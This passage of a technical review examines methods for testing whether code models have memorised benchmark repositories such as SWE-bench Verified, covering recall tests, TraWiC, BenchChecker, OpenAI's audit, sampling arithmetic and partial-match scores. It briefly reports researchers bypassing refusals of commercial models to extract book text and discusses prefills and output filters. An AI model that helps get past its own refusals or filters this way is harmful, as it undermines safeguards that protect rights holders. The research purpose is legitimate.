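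Even that small part could have another source, because the prompt tells the model to resolve the issue, and a model that does so by reasoning will also write something closer to the fixed version. The fresh issues partly answer this objection, since the models had the same instruction there and most of them ended up nearer the buggy code, though this might be because the newer issues were harder to solve. The prompt did not contain the buggy code, so the lean towards it may mean that the models remembered the old function and reproduced it, bug included.

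A model can also learn the fixed version without training on the benchmark. Model developers usually collect recent copies of repositories, and a merged fix normally stays in the code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 79% of the SWE-bench Verified patches in The Stack v2, a public training set of code collected up to September 2023. Ordinary training on GitHub code would therefore make a model favour the fixed version, so this preference does not show that the model saw the issue paired with its fix.

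### Continuing from the lines before a change

Liang and colleagues' third task, prefix completion, leaves out the issue text. For each place a reference patch changes, they gave the model the lines just before it and asked it to continue. They then checked whether its output exactly matched the fixed code for as many lines as the patch modifies there. They counted a benchmark task as compromised if at least one of its changed blocks matched.

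| Model | SWE-bench Verified tasks with at least one exact match |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.7% |

Without the issue text, the model has no bug report to reason from, and an exact match is a stricter standard than five-token overlap. But an exact match is stronger evidence of memorisation when it is longer. A model would be unlikely to reproduce twenty changed lines without having memorised them, whereas many fixes change a single line that a programmer could predict from the lines above it. Liang and colleagues do not report how long the matching blocks were, so we cannot tell how many were only one or two predictable lines.

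One of the benchmark's Astropy tasks shows how this can happen. The function `_cstack` combines two matrices. The code for the left matrix ends by copying in `left`, but the code for the right matrix ends in `= 1`, and the entire fix is to change `1` to `right`. A model that had read the code for the left matrix and knew nothing else about Astropy could write the correct line by following the same pattern. Bugs often break the pattern of the surrounding code, so a model that merely predicts sensible code will sometimes write the fix.

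The counting rule adds to the problem. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing any one changed block, a task with four blocks would count as compromised about 19% of the time. The researchers could have estimated the effect of guessing by running the same test on their fresh issues, but they report results only for SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4 Opus probably remembered some of these fixes, given its results on the other two tasks, but the 31.6% is better read as an upper limit on the share it recited than as an estimate. The patch-continuation test by Cuadron and Gupta reveals more of the answer, because its prompt includes the start of the changed block, but it does have comparison blocks from the same repositories.

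### Filling in masked elements

At the far end of the range, the model sees a whole file except for one name, string or comment. Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Trained Without My Consent*, built a tool called TraWiC on this idea. It is meant to detect whether a model's training data included a given file or project, so the recall of each element is only a means of measuring exposure. TraWiC works in five steps:

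1. It extracts six kinds of element from a Python file: variable names, function names, class names, strings (pieces of text that the program handles), comments and docstrings.
2. It blanks out one element at a time and asks the model to fill the gap, given everything before and after it. Many code models learn this task, called fill-in-the-middle, during training.
3. It counts hits. A name must match exactly. A string, comment or docstring only has to be similar enough, according to a score based on how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other.
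4. For each kind of element, it divides the hits by the number of attempts, so that six numbers describe each file.
5. It passes the six numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers first train this classifier on files whose status they know.

The researchers chose SantaCoder because its training data, a public collection of code called The Stack, is known. They used 9,409 files from 263 repositories, including 1,866 files that SantaCoder had not trained on. TraWiC classified 83.87% of the test files correctly. It correctly identified 89% of the files SantaCoder had trained on and 72% of those it had not. These rates imply that about 70% of the test files came from the training set. Labelling every file as training data would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, which is a better baseline for the 83.87% than the 50% expected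 from random guessing.

The TraWiC paper highlights a detection rate of up to 99.19% for whole projects in the training data. With the same settings, TraWiC correctly cleared only 2.92% of projects that were not in the training data. It flagged almost every project, so the high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell the two groups apart.

#### Problems with the SantaCoder test

The classifier could have learned to recognise files excluded from SantaCoder's training data by their missing comments, without relying on SantaCoder's memory. SantaCoder's developers had removed files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text, so many of the excluded files probably had almost no comments. In the paper's worked example, a file without any classes gets a score of 0 for class names, so a file without comments would presumably get 0 for comments. TraWiC did best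 on single files when it accepted even loosely similar comments as hits, and comments and docstrings carried more weight in the classifier at that setting. Both results fit this explanation, but neither establishes it.

Majdinasab and colleagues also tested two models whose original training data are secret, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. They trained both further on files from 25 repositories that appeared after the models' release, and held back another 26 repositories. TraWiC classified 83% of single files correctly for Llama-2 and 86% for Mistral. This comparison does not depend on SantaCoder's comment filter. However, the extra training went over the same fill-in-the-gap exercises as the test three times, so the models probably remembered these files better than they would after ordinary training.

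The prompt can also contain the answer. The TraWiC paper defines masking as replacing every occurrence of an element, but it describes its worked example as leaving everything except the one element in place. The example is a short script that defines two functions and calls both at the end. If TraWiC masked a function's name only in the definition, the model could read the name in the call. A tester who copies the method should mask every occurrence.

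#### The comparison with clone detection

The researchers tested two clone detectors, which are tools that find copied code, on the same question. They gave SantaCoder the first half of each function or class and let it write the second. The detectors, NiCad and JPlag, then searched for matches between SantaCoder's output and a random sample of its training projects. At their best settings, NiCad was right 47.64% of the time and JPlag 55%.

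The comparison favours TraWiC because the clone detectors could not find code that SantaCoder recited from projects outside the sample. The sample covered at most 10% of the training projects, since checking every file against every other would have taken too long. A tester interested in one particular repository can compare the model's output directly with that repository. The results show that searching for a match in a tenth of the training data works badly, but they don't show how well a clone detector would do if given the right file.

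TraWiC dates from 2024, and the models it used were small even then. It relies on fill-in-the-middle, which makes it awkward to use with current commercial models that only offer a chat interface. The tester would have to describe the gap in words, so the results could depend on the phrasing, which the researchers chose fill-in-the-middle partly to avoid.

### Why odd details count for more than ordinary logic

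When SantaCoder missed an exact match, its output often contained the right name among other tokens, and Majdinasab and colleagues counted how often this happened for files inside and outside the training data. For variable names, it happened in 61% of cases for both. For function names the rates were 14% and 12%, and for class names they were 11% and 5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the weight of a match as evidence:

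weight = P(match if the file was in training) / P(match if it was not)

A matching class name has a weight of about 2.2, so it roughly doubles the odds that the model trained on the file. The weight is 1.2 for function names and 1 for variable names, so a matching variable name doesn't change the odds. A model can easily predict variable names from the surrounding code, or see them elsewhere in the file, whether or not it trained on that file.

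The same reasoning applies to function bodies. Ordinary logic has a weight close to 1, because the task itself limits what a competent programmer can write. There are only so many ways to check that a list is not empty or to loop over the rows of a table. Elements that the task does not dictate have a much higher weight:

- **Comments** do not affect what the program does, so a programmer could word them in countless ways. The comment that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted from Astropy was good evidence for this reason.
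- **Odd constants**, such as Quake's `0x5f3759df`, are values that logic alone does not supply. In an example from Meeus and colleagues, a function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model that had trained on it wrote a function that behaved the same way on 80% of test inputs, while the model that had not trained on it matched on none.
- **Misspellings** go against a model's habits, since most of its training text spells the word correctly. An exception is a misspelling that has become standard, such as `Referer`, the name of a field in web requests.
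- **Dead code**, which never runs, serves no purpose that a model could reason towards. The Quake function includes a second refinement step that its programmers disabled by turning it into a comment. A model writing a fast square root from scratch would have no reason to include it.

BenchChecker, a procedure by Wu and colleagues, gives a model the start of a code snippet and asks for the next word. It uses only snippets that occur more than once in the repository, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The target word must be rare in a large collection of other repositories and hard to predict from the snippet. The researchers judge predictability with a small language model, which is less likely to have memorised the repository. They draw many answers for each question and count a hit if any is exactly right.

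They then work out how likely that number of hits would be for a repository the model had never seen. If the chance of a lucky hit is P₀, the probability of at least k hits in n questions is

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. For Python, a value of about 0.08 for P₀ worked best. With 40 questions, luck would then produce about three hits on average, and the chance of eight or more is about 1.3%. BenchChecker also gives rarer and less predictable words more weight. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the researchers remove near-duplicates first.

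They checked the procedure on StarCoder, an open model, using the SWE-bench Verified repositories and 100 Python repositories created after its training data ended. It separated the two groups perfectly. They then removed one condition at a time:

| Version of the test | Seen repositories detected | Unseen repositories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 100% | 0% |
| Target word need not be rare | 87% | 49% |
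| Target word may be predictable | 95% | 32% |
| Snippet need not repeat | 43% | 6% |

When the test did not require words to be rare, it wrongly flagged almost half of the unseen repositories. A recall test that scores every line of a function equally has a similar flaw, because it gives credit for code that any model would write.

With all the conditions in place, BenchChecker found evidence that every commercial model in the study had trained on the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues expected this because the projects are popular.

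Rare words can still mislead when projects share code. Across the researchers' tests of this kind, 90% of the false alarms came from new repositories that had reused older code. One of these repositories was built on a common template for business applications and contained the rare name `AuthorizationScope`, which the model had memorised from another project. Before treating an odd detail as evidence about one repository, a tester should search for it in other repositories.

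In the last row of the table, where the snippets did not have to repeat, the test missed more than half of the repositories that StarCoder had trained on. A strange comment that appears once in a project is excellent evidence if the model recalls it, but the model usually will not recall it, even if it trained on the file.

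## Prompts, repeated sampling and refusals

A model that fails a recall test may still have the code stored in its weights, because what it can output depends on how the tester asks. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the text that preceded it in Wikipedia, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33% of them.

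The direction of the question also mattered. A model might correctly state where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club, even though it picks the right answer from a list. If the same is true of code, a model could name a class when given its file but not the file when given the class. A tester who asks in only one direction could miss some of what the model has memorised.

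### Base models and chat models

A base model is trained only to continue text, so the natural test is prefix continuation, which means giving it the first lines of a file and seeing whether it reproduces the rest. A chat model has been further trained to answer requests, so it may explain the lines or look for bugs instead. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that prefix continuation suits base models better. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, adds that chat models tend not to emit training data under the standard procedures, although further training on other text can make them do so again. Developers of commercial models usually offer only the chat version, so a failed continuation may be due to chat training rather than a lack of memorisation.

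A tester can get round this by turning the continuation into a question. Calderon and colleagues gave each model the original passage twice, once cut off just before the fact and once with a direct question in place of the last sentence. For code, the tester could supply the lines above a function and ask for the function by name.

A tester can also use a prefill, writing the opening words of the model's reply for the model to continue. If the prefill is a function's first line, a chat model is more likely to continue the code than to comment on it. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software, Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a prefill. A tester therefore can't repeat a prefilled test of Claude Opus 4.5 on its successors, and a lower score for a newer model could come from the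 change of method.

### Refusals and output filters

Many chat models also tend to refuse to quote long passages from published works. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers gave four commercial models a short phrase from the start of a book and asked them to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals. A tester who counted those refusals as failures to recall the text would have been wrong about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

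Refusals affect tests of code too. Claude Opus 5 refused a third of the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's patch-continuation test. If a model refuses to write out 30 of 100 functions and reproduces 14 of the other 70, its rate is 20% of the functions it attempted. The rate over all 100 is 14% if every refusal counts as a failure and 44% if every refusal counts as a success. The 20% is a fair estimate for all 100 only if the model would have done equally well on the functions it refused. There is little reason to expect that, since it might refuse more often when it recognises the code or when the file opens with a copyright notice.

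Some services also run a filter over the output, separate from the model's own training. Google Cloud lists `RECITATION` among the reasons why a Gemini model may stop writing, and defines it as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations". Such a stop is not evidence for or against memory. In a forum post, *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a developer describes getting one while asking Gemini to reorganise code that was already in the prompt. The tester should record these stops separately from wrong answers and refusals. The same goes for replies that reach the length limit before the model has answered.

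### Hints and surrounding text

A correct answer is weaker evidence of memorisation when the prompt reveals more, so the tester has to track how much the model has been told. The piece-by-piece test by Chen and colleagues allows this because its experts moved from broad points in the issue to specific ones. A tester who copies this design should record how much text the model had seen when it first gave a correct detail. Naming the right file from the identifier alone is much better evidence of memory than naming it after reading most of the issue.

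A prompt can also give away an answer without containing it. Cooper discusses *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which asked models to expand summaries of book passages and then counted runs of five or more words that matched the book, discounting any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The summary supplied almost all of them, but never five in a row, so the check would not catch it.

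The same thing happens if a tester describes a function step by step and asks the model to write it. A description such as "returns nothing if the username or password is missing" leaves few ways to write the first line.

Text in the prompt can change the result even if it is unrelated to the code. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that three open chat models assigned to the correct next 32 tokens of 50,000 web passages. Each prompt was the passage's prefix, either alone or after a related or unrelated document. Adding a document moved some passages above the study's threshold for extraction, but moved more below it. Nearly all the changes were in passages close to the threshold. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, and the results varied less as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens.

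The threshold was low, admitting any continuation with a probability above roughly one in nine million, or about 0.61 per token on average. So the passages that changed status would practically never appear in a model's output. The general point probably still holds for code, where a system prompt or an earlier question in the same conversation could decide a borderline case. Starting a new conversation for each question removes the effect of earlier questions.

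### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which improves their recall of facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models on two question sets, using the same weights with reasoning on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised the count for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions needed no logical steps, which suggests that reasoning helped the models retrieve what they had stored.

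Part of the gain from reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one question set was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Much of the remaining gain came from the model recalling related facts before answering. However, the model was more likely to answer wrongly when it had made up one of those facts.

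Reasoning models do not necessarily make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The effect is small, but it means prompt wording still matters for models that already reason.

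For code, the benefit of reasoning is harder to interpret, because a model can often work out what a function has to do, whereas it cannot work out where Oasis first played. Reasoning might help it remember the original or write a good substitute. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues measured storage without reasoning because a model can infer some facts from others. With reasoning on, the same models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. A tester could run a code test with and without reasoning. A long match without reasoning is the clearer evidence of memorisation, and a gain from reasoning means little until the tester knows how much reasoning improves the score on code the model has never seen.

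### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI automated the search for a prompt that reveals what a model has memorised. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details of the task from another model. After each reply, GPT-5 could change the system prompt, the question, the prefill or its whole approach. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview because they were not reasoning models.

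A judge model graded how much new task-specific information each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". For each strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

This is a good way to find out whether a model has memorised anything, because a single badly worded question cannot hide it, but it is a poor way to measure how much. GPT-5 could see the answer, so its questions could steer the other model towards it, and the second judge may have missed some of this steering. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks received each grade. It also describes no run on tasks too new for the models to have seen, so we can't tell how often 15 turns with a well-informed questioner would produce a "strong" result by inference rather than memory. The three published examples differ a good deal in what they establish.

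#### GPT-5.2 and the Django login function

GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2 with the task's identifier and the hint "... shouldn't make a database query when username is None" to produce the full sentence and the code change. GPT-5.2 named the method `ModelBackend.authenticate()` and its file, and proposed returning early `if username is None or password is None`, which is exactly the condition in the reference patch.

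However, the hint nearly states the fix. To avoid a query when the username is missing, the code has to check for a missing username and stop. `ModelBackend` is Django's standard login code, so general knowledge of Django would lead a model there first. The password check is the best sign of memorisation because the hint doesn't mention the password, but a careful programmer might well have added it.

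OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 output the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines in the wrong place. Some Django projects identify users by a field other than the username, such as an email address. If the caller gives no username, the function looks for this other field, and the reference patch adds the check after that step. GPT-5.2 put the check at the top, so a login that supplied an email address instead of a username would fail. It also gave line 1 as the start of the change, when the real one starts at line 39, and labelled its answer approximate.

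The unchanged lines that GPT-5.2 wrote around the fix match Django's code, including the call to `get_by_natural_key`. So the example is better evidence that the model remembered the old function than that it remembered the fix, which it could have reconstructed.

#### Claude Opus 4.5 and the Astropy comment

In the second example, GPT-5 generated a prompt about an Astropy issue on "stopping the automatic conversion of structured ndarrays into a mixin". The prompt called for the file, the function, the comment above a certain condition and the code beneath that comment. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct path and function, followed by a two-line comment and four lines of code that all match the original.

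The question shows that there is a condition with a comment above it, and roughly what both are about, but not the wording of the comment, the variable `data_is_mixin` or the test `len(data.dtype) > 1`. The model is very unlikely to have inferred all six lines correctly, so its answer is strong evidence that it had memorised part of the file.

The quoted lines are weaker evidence that the model had memorised the benchmark task, because the fix deletes them. The deletion follows from the question, which mentions stopping the conversion, although OpenAI describes the lines as the change that the fix introduced. The distinction matters little when testing whether a model has memorised a repository, but a lot when claiming that it has seen the answer to a benchmark task.

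#### Gemini 3 Flash and the username validators

The third example has no such hint. GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash with only the identifier `django__django-11099` and a request for the task's text and the complete patch. According to Gemini's reply, Django's two username validators accept a trailing newline, and their pattern should end in `\Z` instead of `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, whereas `\Z` matches only at the end. Gemini's patch makes the right change in both classes.

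Gemini's patch also started its blocks of changes at lines 7 and 17, as the reference patch does. A model that had memorised the whole file could in principle count the lines, but it would first have to know that change number 11099 concerned this file, and nothing in the number indicates that the change involves usernames. Of the three examples, this is the only clear evidence that a model remembered a fix.

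However, Gemini recalled the issue less exactly than the patch. GPT-5 had asked for the text character for character, but Gemini gave the title as "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines" instead of "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". The example also does not show where Gemini learned the fix, since the same change and number appear in Django's public history on GitHub.

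#### The comparison with SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It found contamination there too, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference patch verbatim. This makes it less likely that the procedure would show strong contamination on any benchmark. The difference in complete patches could partly be due to length, though, since a model is less likely to reproduce a long patch exactly than a short one, even if it has memorised both equally well.

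OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement at the time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken because of faulty tests or unclear instructions. These problems don't affect the finding about recall.

### The number of samples

A model that does not reproduce a function at the first attempt may do so at the tenth. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring how likely a model is to output a passage, instead of checking one output. If q is the chance that a single sample reproduces the passage exactly (the product of its token probabilities), the chance that at least one of n independent samples reproduces it is

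1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Solving this for n gives the number of samples needed to reach a chosen probability c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − q)

The table applies both formulas to a function body of 200 tokens.

| Average token probability | Chance per sample | Chance in 20 samples | Samples for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 82% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 13% | 94% | about 16 |
| 0.98 | 1.8% | 30% | about 130 |
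| 0.95 | 0.0035% | 0.07% | about 66,000 |

A small change in the average token probability can determine whether a tester will almost certainly see a 200-token function or almost certainly won't. This average must be the geometric mean, the number whose 200th power is the chance of getting the function in one sample. An ordinary average can mislead. If a model is certain of 199 tokens and gives the last one a probability of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.995, but the chance per sample is only 1%.

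Passage length matters just as much. At an average per-token probability of 0.99, a sample reproduces a 50-token passage 61% of the time and a 500-token passage 0.7% of the time. A tester who compares repositories by the share of whole functions reproduced will therefore find less memorisation where functions are longer. Comparing passages of a fixed length avoids this.

#### What greedy decoding misses

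Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result, which can depend on a single token. Hayes and colleagues show this with a 50-token passage and Pythia 12B, an open model whose training data are public. The correct token ranked first in probability at every position except one, where it ranked second, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage there. Sampling reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so 13 samples would have about a 90% chance of including it.

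The same pattern held across 10,000 emails that were in the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while 9.04% were extractable with enough samples. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo was more extractable at every number of samples.

With few samples, greedy decoding can find more than sampling does. For Pythia 2.8B, the sampling rate, which counts emails with at least an even chance of appearing, caught up with the greedy rate only at 17 samples. In the table's last row, greedy decoding would reproduce the function every time if each correct token were the model's first choice, while 20 samples would almost certainly miss it. A tester should therefore use both methods where the model permits it. Anthropic, for example, rejects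 requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that change the sampling settings from their defaults, so a tester cannot ask them for greedy decoding.

If an interface reveals the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies, one query is enough to calculate q, the probability that a single sample reproduces that text. Hayes and colleagues checked this by also drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. Commercial services often do not reveal these probabilities, so testers can only sample. Finding no match in 20 samples rules out little, since a function with a 13% chance per sample would produce no match about 6% of the time. Counting near-verbatim matches also makes q harder to calculate, because it becomes the sum of the probabilities of every output that is close enough to the original.

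#### Matches by luck

More samples also make it more likely that a model will produce the code without having memorised it. For exact matches of 50 tokens, this effect seems small. Hayes and colleagues found that only 0.3% of emails that Pythia 2.8B had not trained on had at least a 90% chance of appearing in half a million samples, compared with 4.4% of emails in its training data. Code is more repetitive than email, so the rate for unseen code could well be higher.

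Pooling repeated samples can have a large effect when the matches are short. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* drew 100 samples for every passage and marked a word of the book as covered if any sample contained it in a matching run of five words. Cooper counted 24 of the paper's 243 results that put coverage at 20 to 51% of a book, although no single sample matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. Pooling many samples is therefore risky in a recall test on file names or signatures, where every answer is short. The share of samples that are correct is a better measure than whether any sample was correct.

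### A minimal protocol

A tester can deal with most of these problems by fixing a few things in advance:

1. **Confirm that tools are off.** Use an interface that lets the tester control which tools the model has, give it none, and check each reply for signs of a search. A question about a repository published after the knowledge cutoff is a useful check, because a long exact answer would mean that the model is still looking things up.
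2. **Use several prompts.** For example, ask for the function by name, ask the model to continue the file, and ask for the location of a named function. Report the result for each prompt, and keep the full text of each, including any system prompt or prefill.
3. **Fix the number of samples.** Twenty per prompt is affordable and would find most 200-token functions whose average token probability is 0.99 or higher. Add one greedy answer if the model allows it, and state whether reasoning was on.
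4. **Count refusals separately.** Sort the replies into answers, refusals, filter stops and replies cut off by the length limit. Give the success rate among the answers, together with the number in each of the other groups.
5. **Spend the same effort on control code.** Use the same prompts and the same number of samples on code that the model cannot have seen. If the tester improved the prompts by trial and error on the target repository, the control code needs the same number of rounds. With three prompts and 20 samples each, a model has 60 attempts at every question, and an answer that it guesses 1% of the time will turn up at least once with a probability of 45%.

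## Scoring partial matches

When a model writes out a function from memory, the result is often close to the original without being identical, so the tester needs a rule for giving partial credit. Several measures are in common use, and they can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. An invented function shows why. It works out how many seconds a program should wait before repeating a failed request:

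```python
# Original
def retry_delay(attempt):
    return min(30, 0.7 * 2 ** attempt) + 0.13

# Output A
def retry_delay(n):
    return min(30, 0.7 * 2 ** n) + 0.13

# Output B
def retry_delay(attempt):
    return min(60, 1.0 * 2 ** attempt) + 0.1
```

The original has 19 tokens if every name, number, bracket and operator counts as one. Models split text into tokens differently, so a tester who compares models should count with one fixed tokeniser, as *E2E-SWE* does.

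Many programs double the wait after each failure up to a cap, so a model could write that logic without having seen this code. The constants 0.7 and 0.13 are arbitrary, and 30 is only one of several common caps. Output A reproduces all three and changes only the parameter's name. Output B has the standard form with the wrong constants. A is much better evidence of memorisation, so a useful measure should score it well above B.

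### Exact matches and shared runs

Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, so A and B both score 0. Testers usually apply it to passages of a fixed length, as Carlini and colleagues did, and Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes this kind of test as the most widely adopted. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation unless the text is predictable, but a single changed token reduces the score to 0.

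The longest common run is the longest sequence of consecutive tokens that occurs in both texts, often divided by the length of the original. A's longest run is 11 tokens, from the bracket after the parameter to the `**`. B's is 9 tokens, from `def` to the bracket after `min`. Matches outside the longest run don't count, so a function with one run of 30 matching tokens scores the same as a function with five such runs.

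A tester can instead add up all the long runs:

share in long runs = output tokens inside exact runs of at least 25 tokens / all output tokens

*ReproBAIT* (2026) uses this measure. It asked coding agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology, such as the protein-design program ProteinMPNN, from the paper or from its abstract alone. For ProteinMPNN, the average share was 6.3% for Claude Opus 5 with the abstract and 2.7% for Kimi K3 with the paper. Yet a judge model that read the transcripts found clear evidence of recall in two of Opus 5's three attempts and in all three of Kimi K3's. "Clear" meant that the agent had accurately reproduced several details that were not obvious. The judge was weaker than the agents and may have made mistakes, but an agent can also reword remembered code, which a count of exact runs would miss.

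The 25-token minimum also rules out short functions. A perfect copy of `retry_delay` on its own would score 0, because it has only 19 tokens.

### Five-token overlap

Liang and colleagues used a much shorter run for their function-reproduction task:

overlap = five-token runs in the output that also occur in the original / all five-token runs in the output

A repeated phrase counts only as many times as it appears in the original, so a model cannot raise its score by writing a phrase ten times when the original contains it once.

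The retry function has 15 overlapping runs of five tokens. Changing a token breaks every run that contains it, which is up to five runs for a token in the middle but only one for the last token. In A, the two renamed tokens break four runs each, which leaves 7 of 15. In B, the first two wrong constants are close together and break seven runs between them, and the third is the last token and breaks one, which also leaves 7 of 15. The scores are equal because of where the changes fall, even though the changes differ greatly in importance.

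The result also depends on which length the overlap is divided by. Dividing by the output's length measures how much of what the model wrote came from the original, and dividing by the original's length measures how much of the original it recovered. If a model writes the first 5 lines of a 50-line function perfectly and stops, the overlap is 100% of the output but only about 10% of the original. If it writes the whole function and then adds a page of tests, the overlap is 100% of the original and perhaps 40% of the output.

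*E2E-SWE* measures overlap in runs of 12 tokens, as a share of the output. Its highest result for a single task was 98.49%, from Claude Opus 4.8. The models' programs were generally much smaller than the originals, so this does not mean that the model reproduced 98% of the repository. A program a fifth as long as the original could score 98% while covering less than a fifth of it. A tester should report both the share of the output that matches and the share of the original that is covered.

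### Edit similarity

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Edit similarity scales it by length:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

A needs two token replacements and B needs three, so their token similarities are 0.89 and 0.84. Character similarity ranks B higher. Changing `attempt` to `n` twice takes 14 character edits, while correcting B's three constants takes four. The function has 71 characters, so A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.94. Character similarity gives long names a lot of weight and numbers very little, but a recall test should do the opposite.

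Studies also differ in the divisor. Meeus and colleagues divide by the length of the original, so the score can fall below zero if the output is long. An output that contains the original among other text also scores badly. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, describe a model that wrote the target line perfectly and then added several more lines. The edit distance divided by length was 0.82, close to the value for unrelated text. They therefore slid a window of the target's length along the output and took the smallest distance, which was 0.

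A tester counts an output as near-verbatim if its distance from the target is no more than a chosen maximum. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also defines it this way, for an output and a target of the same length. Pappu and colleagues allowed a distance of up to 0.1, which is a similarity of at least 0.9. Cuadron and Gupta also required a similarity of 0.9 when a model continued a hunk, but only 0.8 when they compared a whole patch with the reference patch. Ordinary similarity was much lower in their results. When ten models worked as agents on the same requests as the human developers, each model's patches had an average similarity of 0.22 to 0.30 to the reference patches.

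### BLEU and the 0.75 threshold

BLEU, which researchers developed to evaluate machine translation, combines matches of several lengths:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the original, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four tokens. The length penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the original, and is 1 otherwise.

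For A, the four shares are 17/19, 14/18, 11/17 and 8/16, which gives a BLEU score of 0.69. For B they are 16/19, 13/18, 11/17 and 9/16, which also gives 0.69. Both fall short of the 0.75 threshold that Ippolito and colleagues proposed for near-verbatim memorisation. They set it high so that their count of memorised outputs would be a reliable lower bound. In their checks, every output above 0.75 was unambiguously memorised, and so were some below it. They chose BLEU over edit distance because language researchers find it easier to interpret, an advantage that isn't specific to code.

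A fixed threshold is also much stricter for short functions than for long ones. Two scattered changes are enough to put the 19-token function below 0.75, but a 200-token function could have 19 scattered tokens wrong and still score 0.75. An edit similarity threshold of 0.9 similarly allows one wrong token in 19 but 20 in 200. A model could therefore get every constant in a long function wrong and still pass, while A fails for renaming a parameter.

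### Syntax trees and data flow

Some measures compare the structure of the code. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which the retry function is a definition that contains a return statement, which contains an addition, and so on. A data-flow graph records which variables each value comes from. CodeBLEU combines both with the text, giving each part equal weight by default:

CodeBLEU = ¼ BLEU + ¼ keyword-weighted BLEU + ¼ syntax-tree match + ¼ data-flow match

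The syntax-tree match is the share of the original's subtrees that also occur in the output, ignoring the names and values at their leaves. The data-flow match is the share of the original's links between variables that also occur in the output, ignoring the variables' names. A and B both have the same structure as the original, so both score 1 on these two parts and about 0.85 overall.

These parts help if a model has renamed variables or changed the layout, but they cannot detect that B's constants are wrong. The keyword-weighted part makes the score worse for a recall test, because it gives the easiest tokens to guess, such as `def` and `return`, five times the weight of other single tokens.

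### Plagiarism detectors

University teachers have long used software to find copied homework, and a tester can use the same programs to compare a model's output with a repository. MOSS, which dates from 1994, uses a method called winnowing:

1. It removes whitespace and other details that a copier could easily change.
2. It computes a hash, a number that stands for a piece of text, for every run of k consecutive symbols.
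3. It slides a window over w consecutive hashes at a time and keeps the smallest hash in each window.
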